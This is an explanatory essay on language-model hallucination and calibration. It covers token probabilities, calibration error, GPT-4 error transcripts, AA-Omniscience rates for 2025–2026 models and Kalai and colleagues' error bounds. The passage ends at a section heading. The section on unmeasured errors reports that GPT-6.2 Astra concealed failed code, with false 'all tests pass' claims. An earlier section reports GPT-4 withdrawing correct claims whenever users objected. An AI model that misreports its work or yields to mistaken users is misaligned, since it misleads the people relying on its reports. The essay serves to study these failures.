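# Why language models state falsehoods with confidence, and whether their statements can be epistemically secure

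## How a language model comes to state something, and the terms needed to judge it

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which piece of text is likely to come next. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on such models. They answer questions, write software and summarise documents, and much of what they output is correct. Some of it is false, and the false parts usually read just as well as the true ones. These falsehoods are commonly called hallucinations. Researchers disagree about why hallucinations happen, to what extent better training can remove them, and whether people have any good reason to believe a chatbot's answers.

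### From question to sentence

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, for the birthday of one of them, Adam Tauman Kalai, a computer scientist at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They asked for a day and month only if the model knew them. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

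To get from the question to a date, the software first cuts the question into tokens, which are entries in a fixed vocabulary. A token may be a whole word or a fragment; the name DEEPSEEK might become D, EEP, SEE and K. The model itself is a neural network, a large web of simple calculations whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights. It turns each token into a list of numbers and refines that list, layer by layer, using information from the surrounding tokens. What comes out at the end, as Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, is a probability for every possible next token, given all the tokens so far:

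P(tokenᵢ | token₁, token₂, …, tokenᵢ₋₁)

The software then selects one token. It may take the most probable token or draw one at random, with more probable tokens more likely to be drawn. It adds the selected token to the text and repeats the calculation on the longer text until the answer is complete.

The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of these steps. To use invented numbers, suppose that after "Kalai's birthday is" the model gives "March" a probability of 0.10, and after "March" it gives "7" a probability of 0.04. The date then has a probability of 0.10 × 0.04 = 0.004, or one in 250, which is only slightly better than a random guess. Hundreds of other dates have similarly low probabilities, but the model still draws one, and the screen shows "Kalai's birthday is March 7." Albert Einstein's birthday, by contrast, appears often in the text that models learn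 from. "March" might get 0.98 and "14" might get 0.99, which gives the date a probability of 0.97. The screen then shows "Einstein's birthday is March 14," in the same wording as the answer about Kalai.

The two sentences have the same grammar and precision, and neither expresses doubt. It is useful to say that the model recalled one date and guessed the other, as long as this means a difference in the probabilities. The training text had almost determined the answer in one case, while in the other it had determined only that a date should come next. The reader doesn't see these probabilities. Asking the same question several times can reveal the difference, as it did with DeepSeek-V3, but few people do this.

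### Where the probabilities come from

The weights get their values in two stages. In the first, pretraining, developers run the network over a body of text that often contains trillions of words from websites, books and computer code. At each point the network assigns probabilities to the next token, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly to make the token that actually came next more probable. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, notes that no sentence in this text is marked true or false. The network has to approximate the language as a whole from examples of fluent writing. The resulting base model is good at continuing a text plausibly and poor at following instructions. Given the prompt "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on", it will very likely supply a date, because a date usually follows such words. In *Evaluating large language models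 for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) expect such a model to spell correctly but invent the date if the training text never gave it.

Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers first train it further on sample conversations, which teach it to answer a question instead of continuing it. They then adjust it to favour replies like those that human judges ranked higher or that an automatic check scored as correct. This stage can teach a model to output "I don't know" and to adopt a particular tone. The model still generates text one token at a time, but with changed probabilities for each token.

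A network trained only to predict text may learn to translate or to solve mathematical problems. Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that a system built this way only ever predicts words, and so has nothing to do with facts. The fallacy is to treat the objective that shaped a system as a full description of what the system does. This reasoning also leaves out post-training, which optimises for other things. We need evidence about trained models to judge whether a network has also learned something that makes its statements worth believing, because we can conclude little either way from the loop alone.

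### Three things called confidence

People who call a model confident may have any of three things in mind.

One is token probability, like the 0.97 for Einstein's birthday. Most users never see it, and many commercial services do not release it. It is the probability of a particular wording, and only indirectly of a claim, because the probability of a single answer is split among "March 14", "14 March" and "the fourteenth of March".

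Reported confidence is the figure a model outputs when a user asks how sure it is. The model generates a reply such as "90%" the same way it generates any other text, and nothing in that process forces the figure to match the token probabilities of the answer it describes.

A model's wording can also convey confidence. "Her birthday is 7 March" sounds surer than "I think it may be in March". But wording is a problematic measure of a model's confidence because it may reflect a learned style of communication, according to *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026).

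The usual standard for comparing the three is calibration, the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Suppose a model gives ten answers and attaches 70% confidence to each. It is calibrated on that set if seven are right, and overconfident by 30 percentage points if only four are. Kalai and colleagues use an example from the statistician Philip Dawid, in which a weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast, and likewise for every other percentage.

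When a model's answers vary in confidence, researchers sort them into bins by confidence level, measure the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it. This average is the expected calibration error. For example, if a model gives five answers at 90% confidence and four are right, the gap is 10 percentage points. If it gives five more at 60% and two are right, the gap is 20 points. The expected calibration error for all ten answers is 0.15, and a perfect score would be 0.

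A well-calibrated model can still state many falsehoods. In the first example, all ten answers have the same 70% confidence, so it doesn't show which three are wrong. A model that gave each of 365 dates an equal chance and printed one of them would be perfectly calibrated about birthdays, but wrong 364 times in 365.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) measured all three kinds of confidence in 23 openly available models, using a thousand questions in each of seven languages. On multiple-choice questions, token probabilities were the best calibrated and reported percentages, which tended to be multiples of five, were the worst. But in a smaller check on free-form answers, both average token probability and hedged wording were very poorly calibrated, with errors of 0.537 and 0.490. The researchers suspect that token probability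 was measuring the text's fluency in that check. Wording also leaves human readers uncertain. When English speakers marked the lowest and highest confidence that a model's phrasing might convey, the two marks were about 23 points apart on average.

The largest of these models had 32 billion parameters (weights), so the ranking may not hold for the biggest commercial systems. It may not even be stable for a given model. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) notes that earlier studies disagree about whether reported or token confidence is better calibrated, and finds that changing the method of measurement can reverse the ranking even when the answers stay the same.

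### Hallucination, abstention and a rival word

A hallucination is a plausible false statement that a model presents as fact. Many researchers use the word more loosely. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences and found that only 35% required the error to be confident or plausible. It also surveyed 24 of the papers' first authors. Twenty-three agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty are different things, and four said their own work had distinguished between them.

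The case for the stricter definition is practical. Current models write fluently by default, so requiring plausible wording excludes almost nothing, whereas a flat assertion gives the reader no cue to check it. If a model writes "I'm not sure, but perhaps 7 March" and the date is wrong, that is an error but not a hallucination under this definition, because the model expressed doubt.

Abstention means declining to answer, by saying "I don't know" or by asking which Kalai the user means. Kim and colleagues group abstentions with hedged answers, which makes sense if the concern is whether the reader is warned. For scoring, it is better to separate the two, because a hedged guess still contains a date that a grader can mark right or wrong.

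Researchers call errors about the world extrinsic and errors that contradict the prompt intrinsic. The invented birthdays are extrinsic, because exposing them takes a source outside the conversation. Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered 2 or 3. This error is intrinsic, because anyone who can spell out the word in the question can find the correct answer, 1. A summary that reverses a claim in a supplied document is also an intrinsic error. The two kinds of error call for different remedies, since counting Ds requires no extra knowledge about the world.

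Several authors prefer a different word from "hallucination". In psychiatry, a hallucination is a perception without an external stimulus, and Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, object that a language model perceives nothing. They propose "confabulation", the clinical term for a false memory that a patient produces without intending to deceive. De Boer, Ciampelli and colleagues (2026), in *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, agree, but limit the likeness to outward behaviour. Patients and models both fill gaps with coherent material, but by very different means. They also consider a model that repeats an error from its training text to be misinformed rather than confabulating.

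"Confabulation" is a better word than "hallucination", but technical authors have given it incompatible meanings. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* uses it for wrong answers that are arbitrary, meaning they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed used to sample the answer. The paper gives the example of a model that answers a question about the cancer drug sotorasib correctly on some runs and incorrectly on others. Kim and colleagues reserve the word for errors that no rephrasing or change of settings will correct, which would exclude the sotorasib case. Most readers know roughly what "hallucination" refers to, even though it is a poor metaphor.

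### True, reliable, or worth believing

In *What is it like to be a bot?* (2024), the philosopher Dan Lloyd concluded from GPT-4's mistakes that none of its statements are "epistemically secure". He had questioned the model in September 2023, when it was one of the most capable available, and he attributed its errors to its lack of anything like the human awareness of time.

Lloyd uses the phrase in his abstract but does not define it in his closing section. There he grants that GPT-4 may be right more often than wrong, and that a user "might get lucky", but he objects that nothing in its output suggests a capacity to recognise its errors as errors. Security must therefore require more than being true, or usually being right. One definition that fits is that a true statement is epistemically secure when its truth is no accident, because the process that produced or checked it would probably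 have caught the error had it been false. This is a reconstruction, and Lloyd might well want something stricter, such as requiring the model itself to catch the error.

Whether a statement is secure in this sense depends on how it was produced as well as what it says. If a model guesses that someone's birthday is 7 March and happens to be right, the statement is true but insecure, because the same random draw would have produced 7 March even if the birthday were 8 March. The same statement is secure if it is made after checking the date against the birth register. The claim that none of GPT-4's statements are secure is therefore a strong one. A high error rate cannot establish it, because a single secure statement would refute it.

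Epistemic warrant is whatever entitles someone to believe a statement, beyond the statement being true. Philosophers disagree about what warrant consists of, but any account has to distinguish three questions that discussions of chatbots often confuse: whether a statement is true, whether the model is reliable, and whether the reader is entitled to believe the statement.

Whether a sentence is true depends on what it says and how the world is, regardless of who or what produced it. A model's reliability is the rate at which it is right about a given subject. The same model might be right about 99 national capitals in 100 but only one obscure birthday in 100, so calling it reliable means little unless we say on what subject. A reader's entitlement to believe a statement also depends on the reader's evidence. Someone with the birth certificate may believe the date however bad the model's record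 is. Someone who has checked the model's answers on capitals many times and found them right may have good reason to believe the next one, even though it could be false.

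## Which errors models make, from GPT-4 to 2026

Lloyd's case against GPT-4 relies heavily on one short exchange from September 2023. In *What is it like to be a bot?* he first asks the model to put the words of a sentence in alphabetical order, which it does correctly. He then makes a request that looks no harder: "Please sort this sentence by word length." A correct answer starts with "by", continues with "this", "sort" and "word" in any order, then "please" and "length" in either order, and ends with "sentence".

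GPT-4 answered "by this word please length sentence sort". The first six words are in the right order, but the four-letter "sort" is at the end. When Lloyd asked whether it was confident, GPT-4 said it was and accurately restated the rule that shorter words come before longer ones. When Lloyd pointed out that "sentence" is longer than "sort", GPT-4 apologised and offered "this in by sort sentence". That version drops three words, puts "this" before two shorter words, and includes an "in" from the earlier sentence about alphabetical order.

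After two more corrections, GPT-4 answered "by sort this Please length sentence", which was right except that "word" was missing. Lloyd then told it to check again, without saying what was wrong. GPT-4 gave a worse answer, "by in this Please sort sentence length", which still lacked "word", included the stray "in" again, and had two words out of order.

Lloyd found the same pattern in many other reported failures. GPT-4 could state the principle a task depended on and then fail to apply it. It contradicted itself from one reply to the next and withdrew almost any claim a user questioned, even when the user was wrong. Receiving text as tokens makes word length and letter counting difficult for a model, but that doesn't explain the missing words.

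Lloyd drew on a longer catalogue of errors, *GPT-4 Can't Reason* (Arkoudas, 2023). Arkoudas tested GPT-4 on 21 problems in areas such as arithmetic, counting, logic and common sense. He made up most of them and altered the well-known ones so that the model could not simply repeat a solution from its training text. He reported that GPT-4 solved none of them.

In one problem, a patient called Mable had a heart rate of 75 at 9 am and a blood pressure of 120/80 at 7 pm, and she died at 11 pm. GPT-4 had to say whether she was alive at noon. It replied that the two readings showed she was alive at 9 am and at 7 pm, but that nobody could be certain about noon without more information. It failed to infer that someone alive at both times must also have been alive in between.

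Arkoudas also gave GPT-4 a trick problem that has no solution. He asked for two properties, P and Q, and an object a, such that everything with P also has Q, a has P, and a lacks Q. The object would have to both have Q and lack it. GPT-4 proposed "even number" for P, "positive number" for Q and −2 for a. It wrote that some even numbers are negative, which rules out the proposal, but a few lines later wrote that the proposal met every condition. When questioned, it tried multiples of four and wrote that the problem might have no solution. Arkoudas then asked it to prove whether a solution exists, and it produced an invalid proof that one does.

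Arkoudas concluded that GPT-4 was incapable of reasoning. He argued that trained people also make mistakes but correct them, whereas GPT-4's errors persisted through repeated questioning. His transcripts support the narrower conclusion that GPT-4's stated reasons could contradict its answers, sometimes within a single reply. They are much weaker evidence of how often this happened, because Arkoudas chose the problems himself and, although he reported that the errors tended to recur, he didn't count them.

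He also limited his verdict to GPT-4 and expected later models to do better. Lloyd had noticed how quickly such lists go out of date, because GPT-4 correctly answered most of the trick questions that GPT-3 had gotten wrong. Both records are now dated, but they are still a useful guide to what to look for in newer models.

### Which errors have faded

Most of the errors that users and researchers have reported are of five kinds: misapplied rules, contradictions across turns, acceptance of false premises, invented references, and wrong answers about rare facts.

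The sorting exchange is an example of a misapplied rule, and so is GPT-4's multiplication in one of Arkoudas's tests, where it gave 1405 × 1421 as 1,996,025 instead of 1,996,505. Errors this simple have largely disappeared from the leading models, though the evidence is indirect. *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis, reports that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64% on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The benchmark has 66 complex tasks, in fields from software to science and security, that a model carries out by typing commands to a computer. A model that lost track of a seven-word list would complete few of them. Some of the improvement probably comes from tools, since a model with a command line can run a program to sort or multiply, and GPT-4 ran no programs in these conversations.

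Models' sensitivity to wording has lasted longer. *Language Models Wrestle with Gaps in Understanding*, an article in Communications of the ACM that discusses OpenAI's 2024 model o1, reports that switching the order of items in a query could produce a wildly wrong answer. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati told the magazine that people call this "jagged intelligence". *From GPT-3 to GPT-5* (2026), a survey of OpenAI's models, finds that reasoning scores can vary significantly with the wording of a test, the tools available and the method of evaluation. A correct answer to one version of a problem is therefore weaker evidence of general competence from a model than from a person.

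Contradiction across turns, such as GPT-4's shifting answers to the P and Q problem, is harder to track over time because most benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) ask each question on its own. Models have since become much better at using long texts, which removes one possible cause. Huxiu's *Gemini 4 Carbon能给谷歌挽尊吗？* (2026), an article on a Chinese technology news site, reports that Gemini 4 Carbon scored 96.2% on the long-context test GraphWalks. A model with that score can use what it output earlier in a conversation, but the test doesn't measure whether its later statements agree with its earlier ones.

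In the P and Q problem, GPT-4 also accepted a false premise. Arkoudas asked it to find an example, which implied that one existed, and the model supplied something in the right format. The same thing can happen when someone asks why a historical figure resigned from a post that he never held. AA-Omniscience, the main test of current models' factual errors, does not measure this, because its designers wanted every question to have a single correct answer. A model that accepted every premise would lose no points. We therefore can't assume that this error has become less common, as bad arithmetic has.

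Models still invent references. A legal citation consists of party names, a court, a year and some numbers in a fixed format, so a fabricated one looks real until someone checks it. Voss (2026) reports in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate* that by June 2026 a public tracker had identified 1,598 US court cases involving citations fabricated by AI, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. In one, the court imposed sanctions of more than $110,000 on attorneys who had submitted 15 nonexistent cases and eight fabricated quotations.

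Voss writes for a trade news site and reports the tracker's count second-hand, so the figure should be treated as approximate. We also can't infer from it whether models invent citations more or less often than they used to. Lawyers now use AI more, and judges and opposing counsel have learned to look for its mistakes, so the count could rise eightfold even if the error rate per citation fell. The cases do establish that models still produced fabricated citations convincing enough to get past the professionals who signed the filings.

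### How often current models guess

Wrong answers about rare facts, like the invented birthdays for Adam Kalai, are the best measured of the five. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that Artificial Analysis built to measure them. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. Only an expert in the field should know the answers. An automated agent wrote the questions from authoritative sources and removed or revised ambiguous ones. The researchers tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

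Models take the test without web search or other tools. The instructions tell them to answer only if they are confident, and say that abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, then gives each reply one of four grades. For example, one question asks for the heating value of coke made from coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The answer "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is incorrect. If a model replies that it isn't certain without checking a reliable source, the question counts as not attempted.

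The hallucination rate is then

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

This formula excludes correct answers and gives the share of the remaining questions that a model answered wrongly, rather than abstaining or giving a partially correct answer.

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) revised the question set, removing published questions and those that had become too easy, adding new ones, and correcting some that were ambiguous or wrong. For the new version, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) gives November rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Artificial Analysis' October results were 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its earlier Gemini 4 Argon.

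The 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra is the share of the questions it failed to get right that it answered falsely, not the share of all its answers that are false. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model gets 600 of 1,000 questions right. If it answers 59% of the other 400 falsely and abstains on the rest, it gives 236 false answers and abstains 164 times. Of its 836 answers, 28% are then false. The table applies the same invented accuracy to all four models, so only the measured rate differs.

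| Model | Measured rate | False answers if 600 of 1,000 are correct | False share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | 236 | 28% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | 200 | 25% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | 44 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | 16 | 3% |

The number of false answers a model gives depends on its accuracy as well as the rate. At a 59% rate, a model that got 900 of 1,000 questions right would give 59 false answers, or 6% of all its answers. If it got 200 right, it would give 472 false answers, or 70%.

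The strongest current model still guesses on more than half of the questions it can't answer. Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at the top, with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so the model must have answered about 12% of the questions incorrectly. It failed to get 21% right, so its hallucination rate, the share of those questions that it answered incorrectly, is roughly 57%, give or take a few points for rounding.

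In the first results, from November 2025, Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that all but three of the 36 models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one when asked a difficult question. The best model, Claude 4.1 Opus, had 36% accuracy and a net score of 4.8. By the same arithmetic, it answered about 31% of the questions incorrectly, which is a hallucination rate of about 49%. Wrong answers fell from about 31 in 100 for the 2025 leader to 12 for the 2026 leader, on a question set that had since lost its easiest items. This improvement came from knowing more, since the tendency to guess didn't fall at all.

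In Jackson and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's GPT-5, at its high reasoning setting, answered 39% of the questions correctly and 81% of the rest incorrectly, so it gave wrong answers to nearly half of all the questions. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that this second rate had dropped from 92% to 51% for OpenAI's models with the release of GPT-6 Astra, while accuracy rose only modestly. Most of the drop must have come from abstaining more. Later that month, Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6.1 Sol replaces GPT-6 Sol* (2026) recorded a smaller drop for the cheaper line, from 60% to 54%, and an eight-point rise in accuracy. GPT-6.2 Astra's rate was 59%, higher than GPT-6 Astra's 51%, but the questions changed between the two measurements, which may explain part of the difference.

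A low rate doesn't require much knowledge. LFM3-1.7B, whose name suggests it has only 1.7 billion parameters, is just behind the two Gemini models on the current list, with a rate of 8%. In the 2025 results, Claude 4.5 Haiku got only 16% of the questions right but had a rate of 26%, far below GPT-5's. A model that abstained on every question would have a perfect rate of 0% and be useless, so the net score is the better single figure for choosing a model. The net score also has a weakness, which Jackson and colleagues acknowledge. In 2025, a model that always abstained would have had a net score of 0 and placed fourth.

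The rate can also change with a model's reasoning setting. Some reports list Gemini 4 Carbon at about 4% and others at 11%. The lower figure matches its medium setting on the current list, and the higher one comes from its high setting. So more computation before answering doesn't necessarily reduce guessing, and a rate quoted without the setting is not very useful.

### What short factual questions leave unmeasured

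The "hallucination rate" is a slightly imprecise measure of hallucination. Grades depend on an answer's meaning and ignore its tone, so a wrong answer that begins "I think it may be" raises the rate as much as a flat assertion does. The formula also leaves out lucky guesses, because they count as correct. This matters little when the answer is a number to one decimal place, but more when a question has only a few plausible answers.

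The share of false answers should be lower in ordinary conversation than on a test designed to be hard, because few people ask a chatbot for the heating value of coke and many chatbots can search the web. But few users begin by telling the model that abstaining is better than being wrong, and without that instruction it may well guess more than it does on the test. Jackson and colleagues warn against assuming that their groupings of models hold for questions of a different difficulty.

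The hallucination rate reported for GPT-6 Astra depends heavily on the measure used. Fortune (2026) compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch announcement and found that the model's stated rate changed from 4.2% to 2% on the day of release. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, changed from 12.2% to 9.4%. OpenAI described such changes as fixes to give its best estimate of performance. On AA-Omniscience, Astra's rate was 51%, about 25 times OpenAI's revised figure, although Astra hallucinated less than Sol on both measures. Comparing rates from different companies therefore requires checking what each one counted.

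Longer work introduces errors that don't arise in one-line answers, such as omission. When Artificial Analysis tested GPT-6.2 Sol on questions about software code, it scored 14 points lower than GPT-6.1 Sol because its replies were more likely to leave out key facts. Such a reply could mislead the reader even if every sentence in it were true.

Models also make claims that don't match the documents they were given, which researchers count among intrinsic errors. Harvey LAB-AA, a legal test on Artificial Analysis' list, now checks each piece of work against its source documents and gives no credit if it contains a material hallucination, even if it meets every other requirement. This is closer to how a client would judge a contract summary, since a single invented clause can make an otherwise accurate summary unacceptable.

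Models that carry out tasks also make statements about their own work, such as "all tests pass". *What GPT-6.2 Astra's hidden failures mean for you* (Owen, 2026) relays a report by the technology site The New Stack that, in OpenAI's own tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was twice as likely to conceal that its code had failed. The headline finding doesn't include the model used for comparison, and a doubled rate may still be low. But a false report of success is a hallucination in the full sense, and AA-Omniscience would never detect it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for the earlier model, covers deception about coding and hallucinations in different chapters. A user can often catch a false report of success more easily than a wrong heating value, by rerunning the tests.

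## Why training on text alone produces false statements

Leading models have largely stopped misapplying simple rules, but they still guess at rare facts. A good account of hallucination should explain both. In their September 2025 preprint, Kalai and colleagues prove that pretraining can make false statements unavoidable for a base model, even if every sentence it learned from was true. This happens when the model reproduces the overall proportions of its training text but cannot tell some truths from falsehoods.

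Kalai and colleagues' proof about hallucination applies to any system fitted to the distribution of a body of text, however it generates its output. People often blame hallucination on writing one word at a time, because a model that has written "Adam Kalai was born on" may have no good way to finish the sentence. Kalai and colleagues point out that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

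### From judging statements to producing them

The proof divides a set of plausible statements into valid statements and errors. A correct birthday and "I don't know" are both valid, and a wrong birthday is an error. The model's error rate is the total probability it gives to the errors, which is how often it will generate a false statement.

A model can avoid all errors by always outputting "I don't know" or by only reciting sentences from a truthful training text. The proof therefore has to show why ordinary training doesn't lead to models like these.

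Kalai and colleagues compare generation with a simpler task, Is-It-Valid, in which a classifier labels each statement valid or erroneous. Half of the test statements come from the same source as the training text, so they are true. The other half are errors, with every possible error equally likely. Any language model can serve as the classifier. If |E| is the number of possible errors, we label a statement valid when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, and erroneous otherwise.

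Suppose a source states the birthdays of ten people, each equally often. With 365 dates per person, there are 3,650 possible statements, of which 10 are true and 3,640 are false. The model was trained on eight of the birthdays and gives each of those true statements a probability of 1/10. It also gives 1/10 to each of the other two people, spread evenly over 365 dates, so each date gets 1/3,650.

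The threshold is 1/3,640. The eight known birthdays are above it, and all other statements are just below or far below it. The classifier correctly rejects every error, but it also rejects the true birthdays of the two unseen people. Those two statements make up a fifth of the true half of the test, or a tenth of the whole test, so the misclassification rate is 0.10. When the same model generates statements, a fifth of them are about the two unseen people, and 364 in 365 of those are wrong, so its error rate is 0.199, about twice the misclassification rate.

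The general result is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements and δ (delta) measures miscalibration. The proof treats statements above and below the threshold separately.

Above the threshold, the classifier's mistakes are the false statements it accepts. Each one makes up 1/(2|E|) of the test, because half of the test is divided equally among the |E| errors. The model gives each of these statements a probability of more than 1/|E|, so it generates them at least twice as often as they appear in the test.

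Below the threshold, the mistakes are true statements that the classifier rejects. True statements make up half of the test, so doubling the weight of these mistakes gives the share of the source text that lies below the threshold, which is 0.20 in the example. A calibrated model puts the same share of its own probability there. If the model is not calibrated, δ is the difference between the two shares. True statements can account for very little of the model's probability below the threshold, since there are at most |V| of them, each with probability at most 1/|E|. The rest must go to false statements. Adding the parts above and below the threshold gives the inequality.

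In the example, |V|/|E| is about 0.003 and δ is zero, so the bound is 0.197, just under the actual error rate of 0.199. The result is useful because it connects false statements to classification errors, which researchers have studied for decades. Anything that makes valid statements hard to recognise also explains why a model generates false ones.

### Why pretraining keeps miscalibration small

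The bound allows a model to make no errors if δ is large. Suppose the model in the example only repeats the eight birthdays it has seen. It is never wrong, but it puts all its probability above the threshold, where only 0.80 of the source text lies, so δ is 0.20 and the bound is below zero. In *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, their notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) apply the same check to a model that always outputs "I don't know". Its error rate is zero and its miscalibration is close to 1.

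Pretraining penalizes both of these models. Its objective, cross-entropy loss, is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. A model that gives no probability to the two missing people has an infinite loss as soon as the source mentions one of them. Milder miscalibration also raises the loss. If the model puts 0.90 of its probability above the threshold when the source has 0.80 there, this split contributes 0.545 to the loss, and correcting it reduces that contribution to 0.500.

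Kalai and colleagues show that this holds generally. If all the above-threshold probabilities are scaled up or down together, the absolute slope of the loss at the model's current setting is exactly δ. When δ isn't zero, some rescaling would therefore lower the loss, and a large network can usually make an adjustment this simple. The argument is about loss on new text from the same source, since a model that had only memorised its training text could do well on that text and badly on anything else.

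The cited evidence is a plot that OpenAI published in 2023. It shows that the GPT-4 base model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that reinforcement learning made it less so. The plot covers one old model choosing among four options, so it supports the argument only modestly.

The theorem allows a model to have both accurate confidence and accurate answers, because δ compares the model's output with its training text. A model that abstains whenever it lacks a person's birthday will have a large δ if the text usually supplies one, even though every confidence figure it reports may be correct. To avoid errors, the model only has to stop matching the proportions of the text.

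### Facts that follow no pattern

A model can't infer a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it has to guess unless the date was in its training text. Kalai and colleagues estimate how often it will have to guess by counting the facts that appear exactly once in the training data, a method that goes back to Alan Turing.

Suppose a training set has ten birthday statements. Five are about Einstein, three are about Marie Curie, and two are about people who each appear in a single obituary. The singleton rate is 2/10, or 20%. If we remove any one statement about Einstein or Curie, the other nine still contain that person's birthday. If we remove one of the two from the obituaries, they don't. So the next statement from the same source has roughly a 20% chance of being about someone whose birthday is not in the training set.

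Training can't make the model's output depend on a date it never saw. For the purposes of the proof, someone might as well pick the unseen person's birthday at random after training has finished. On such statements the classifier does no better than a coin toss, and doubling its 50% error rate gives the whole unseen share. This argument began with Kalai and Vempala's *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which had no place for prompts or abstentions. The 2025 version adds both, and holds with a probability of at least 99%:

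error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of possible wrong answers to a question, or the smallest such number if it varies between questions, and N is the number of training examples. The 2 is the number of valid responses, which are the right date and "I don't know". The term with N allows for an unrepresentative sample.

Take a singleton rate of 0.20, 364 wrong dates, 100 million training examples and perfect calibration:

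- 2/364 ≈ 0.005
- (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 ≈ 0.015
- 0.20 − 0.005 − 0.015 − 0 ≈ 0.18

The base model will therefore give a wrong date in at least 18% of its responses, if people ask about each person as often as the training text mentions them. This minimum falls to about 8% with a smaller training set of a million examples, and disappears with 10,000, because the sampling term alone is then 0.90.

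Kalai and colleagues also construct a calibrated learner whose error rate in the 100-million case would be at most about 20%, so the bound can't be much improved under the same assumptions. This learner memorises every birthday it has seen, even those it saw only once, and gets wrong only birthdays it has never seen. The number of singletons therefore helps estimate how much is missing from the training data, but the singletons aren't necessarily the facts the model gets wrong.

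The theorem assumes that the training text is free of errors, that each question has one correct answer and one way of writing it, and that the correct answers are random and independent of each other. Many real facts are less arbitrary. For example, a person's surname is a clue to where they were born, so a model has a better chance of guessing the birthplace correctly than the theorem assumes.

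A dissertation title has many more plausible wrong answers than a birthday, so the term 2/|E| is close to zero. When Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots for the title of Kalai's dissertation, each gave a different wrong title, and two also named the wrong university. These chatbots had been post-trained, so their answers illustrate the theorem but don't test it.

### Weak models and copied errors

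Missing facts can't explain an intrinsic error such as DeepSeek-V3's miscount of the Ds in DEEPSEEK. Meta's assistant and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better in May 2025, with answers as high as 7. Kalai and colleagues attribute this to a poor model, meaning one that can't represent the rule or hasn't learned it well. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, wrote out the word one letter at a time, marked each letter as D or not D, and arrived at 1. Spelling out the word exposes the individual letters, which its tokens hide. If the two DeepSeek models learned from similar text, the difference in their answers must come from the models themselves.

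A trigram model, the dominant type of language model in the 1980s and 1990s, predicts each word from only the two words before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" and "He lost it and was completely out of" both end in "out of", so the model must give "her mind" the same probability after each, and likewise "his mind". If those are the only two endings and both sentences are equally common, the model will be wrong half of the time. More training text won't help, but a model that looks further back can easily solve the problem.

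Even a better model, however, can't recover a birthday that its training text doesn't contain. Since GPT-4, models have misapplied rules less often but still commonly guess at rare facts, which fits this account. The evidence is encouraging but doesn't prove the account, because models have also gained tools and new kinds of post-training in that time.

Some questions have answers that no practical model can compute. Kalai and colleagues give the example of decrypting a message without the key, which would take too long. Their bound applies to these questions too, and "I don't know" is a valid response to them.

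A third cause is the training text itself, which contains mistakes, myths and conspiracy theories. A model that imitates this text will repeat some of them. Kalai and colleagues assume clean text in their theorems to show that bad data can't be the whole explanation. They have no separate theorem for copied errors, but expect them to push error rates above the theorems' bounds. In the lecture that Horokh and Rizzo recorded, Kalai called such errors more predictable and therefore less interesting.

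Errors copied from the training text are also harder to notice. Repetition helps a model learn a person's birthday, but it also entrenches popular myths. If thousands of pages repeat the same falsehood, the model may give it a high and stable probability, so asking the question again will produce the same wrong answer. The singleton rate does not measure this risk. Post-training reduces some copied errors, including common misconceptions.

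### An experiment with singleton rates

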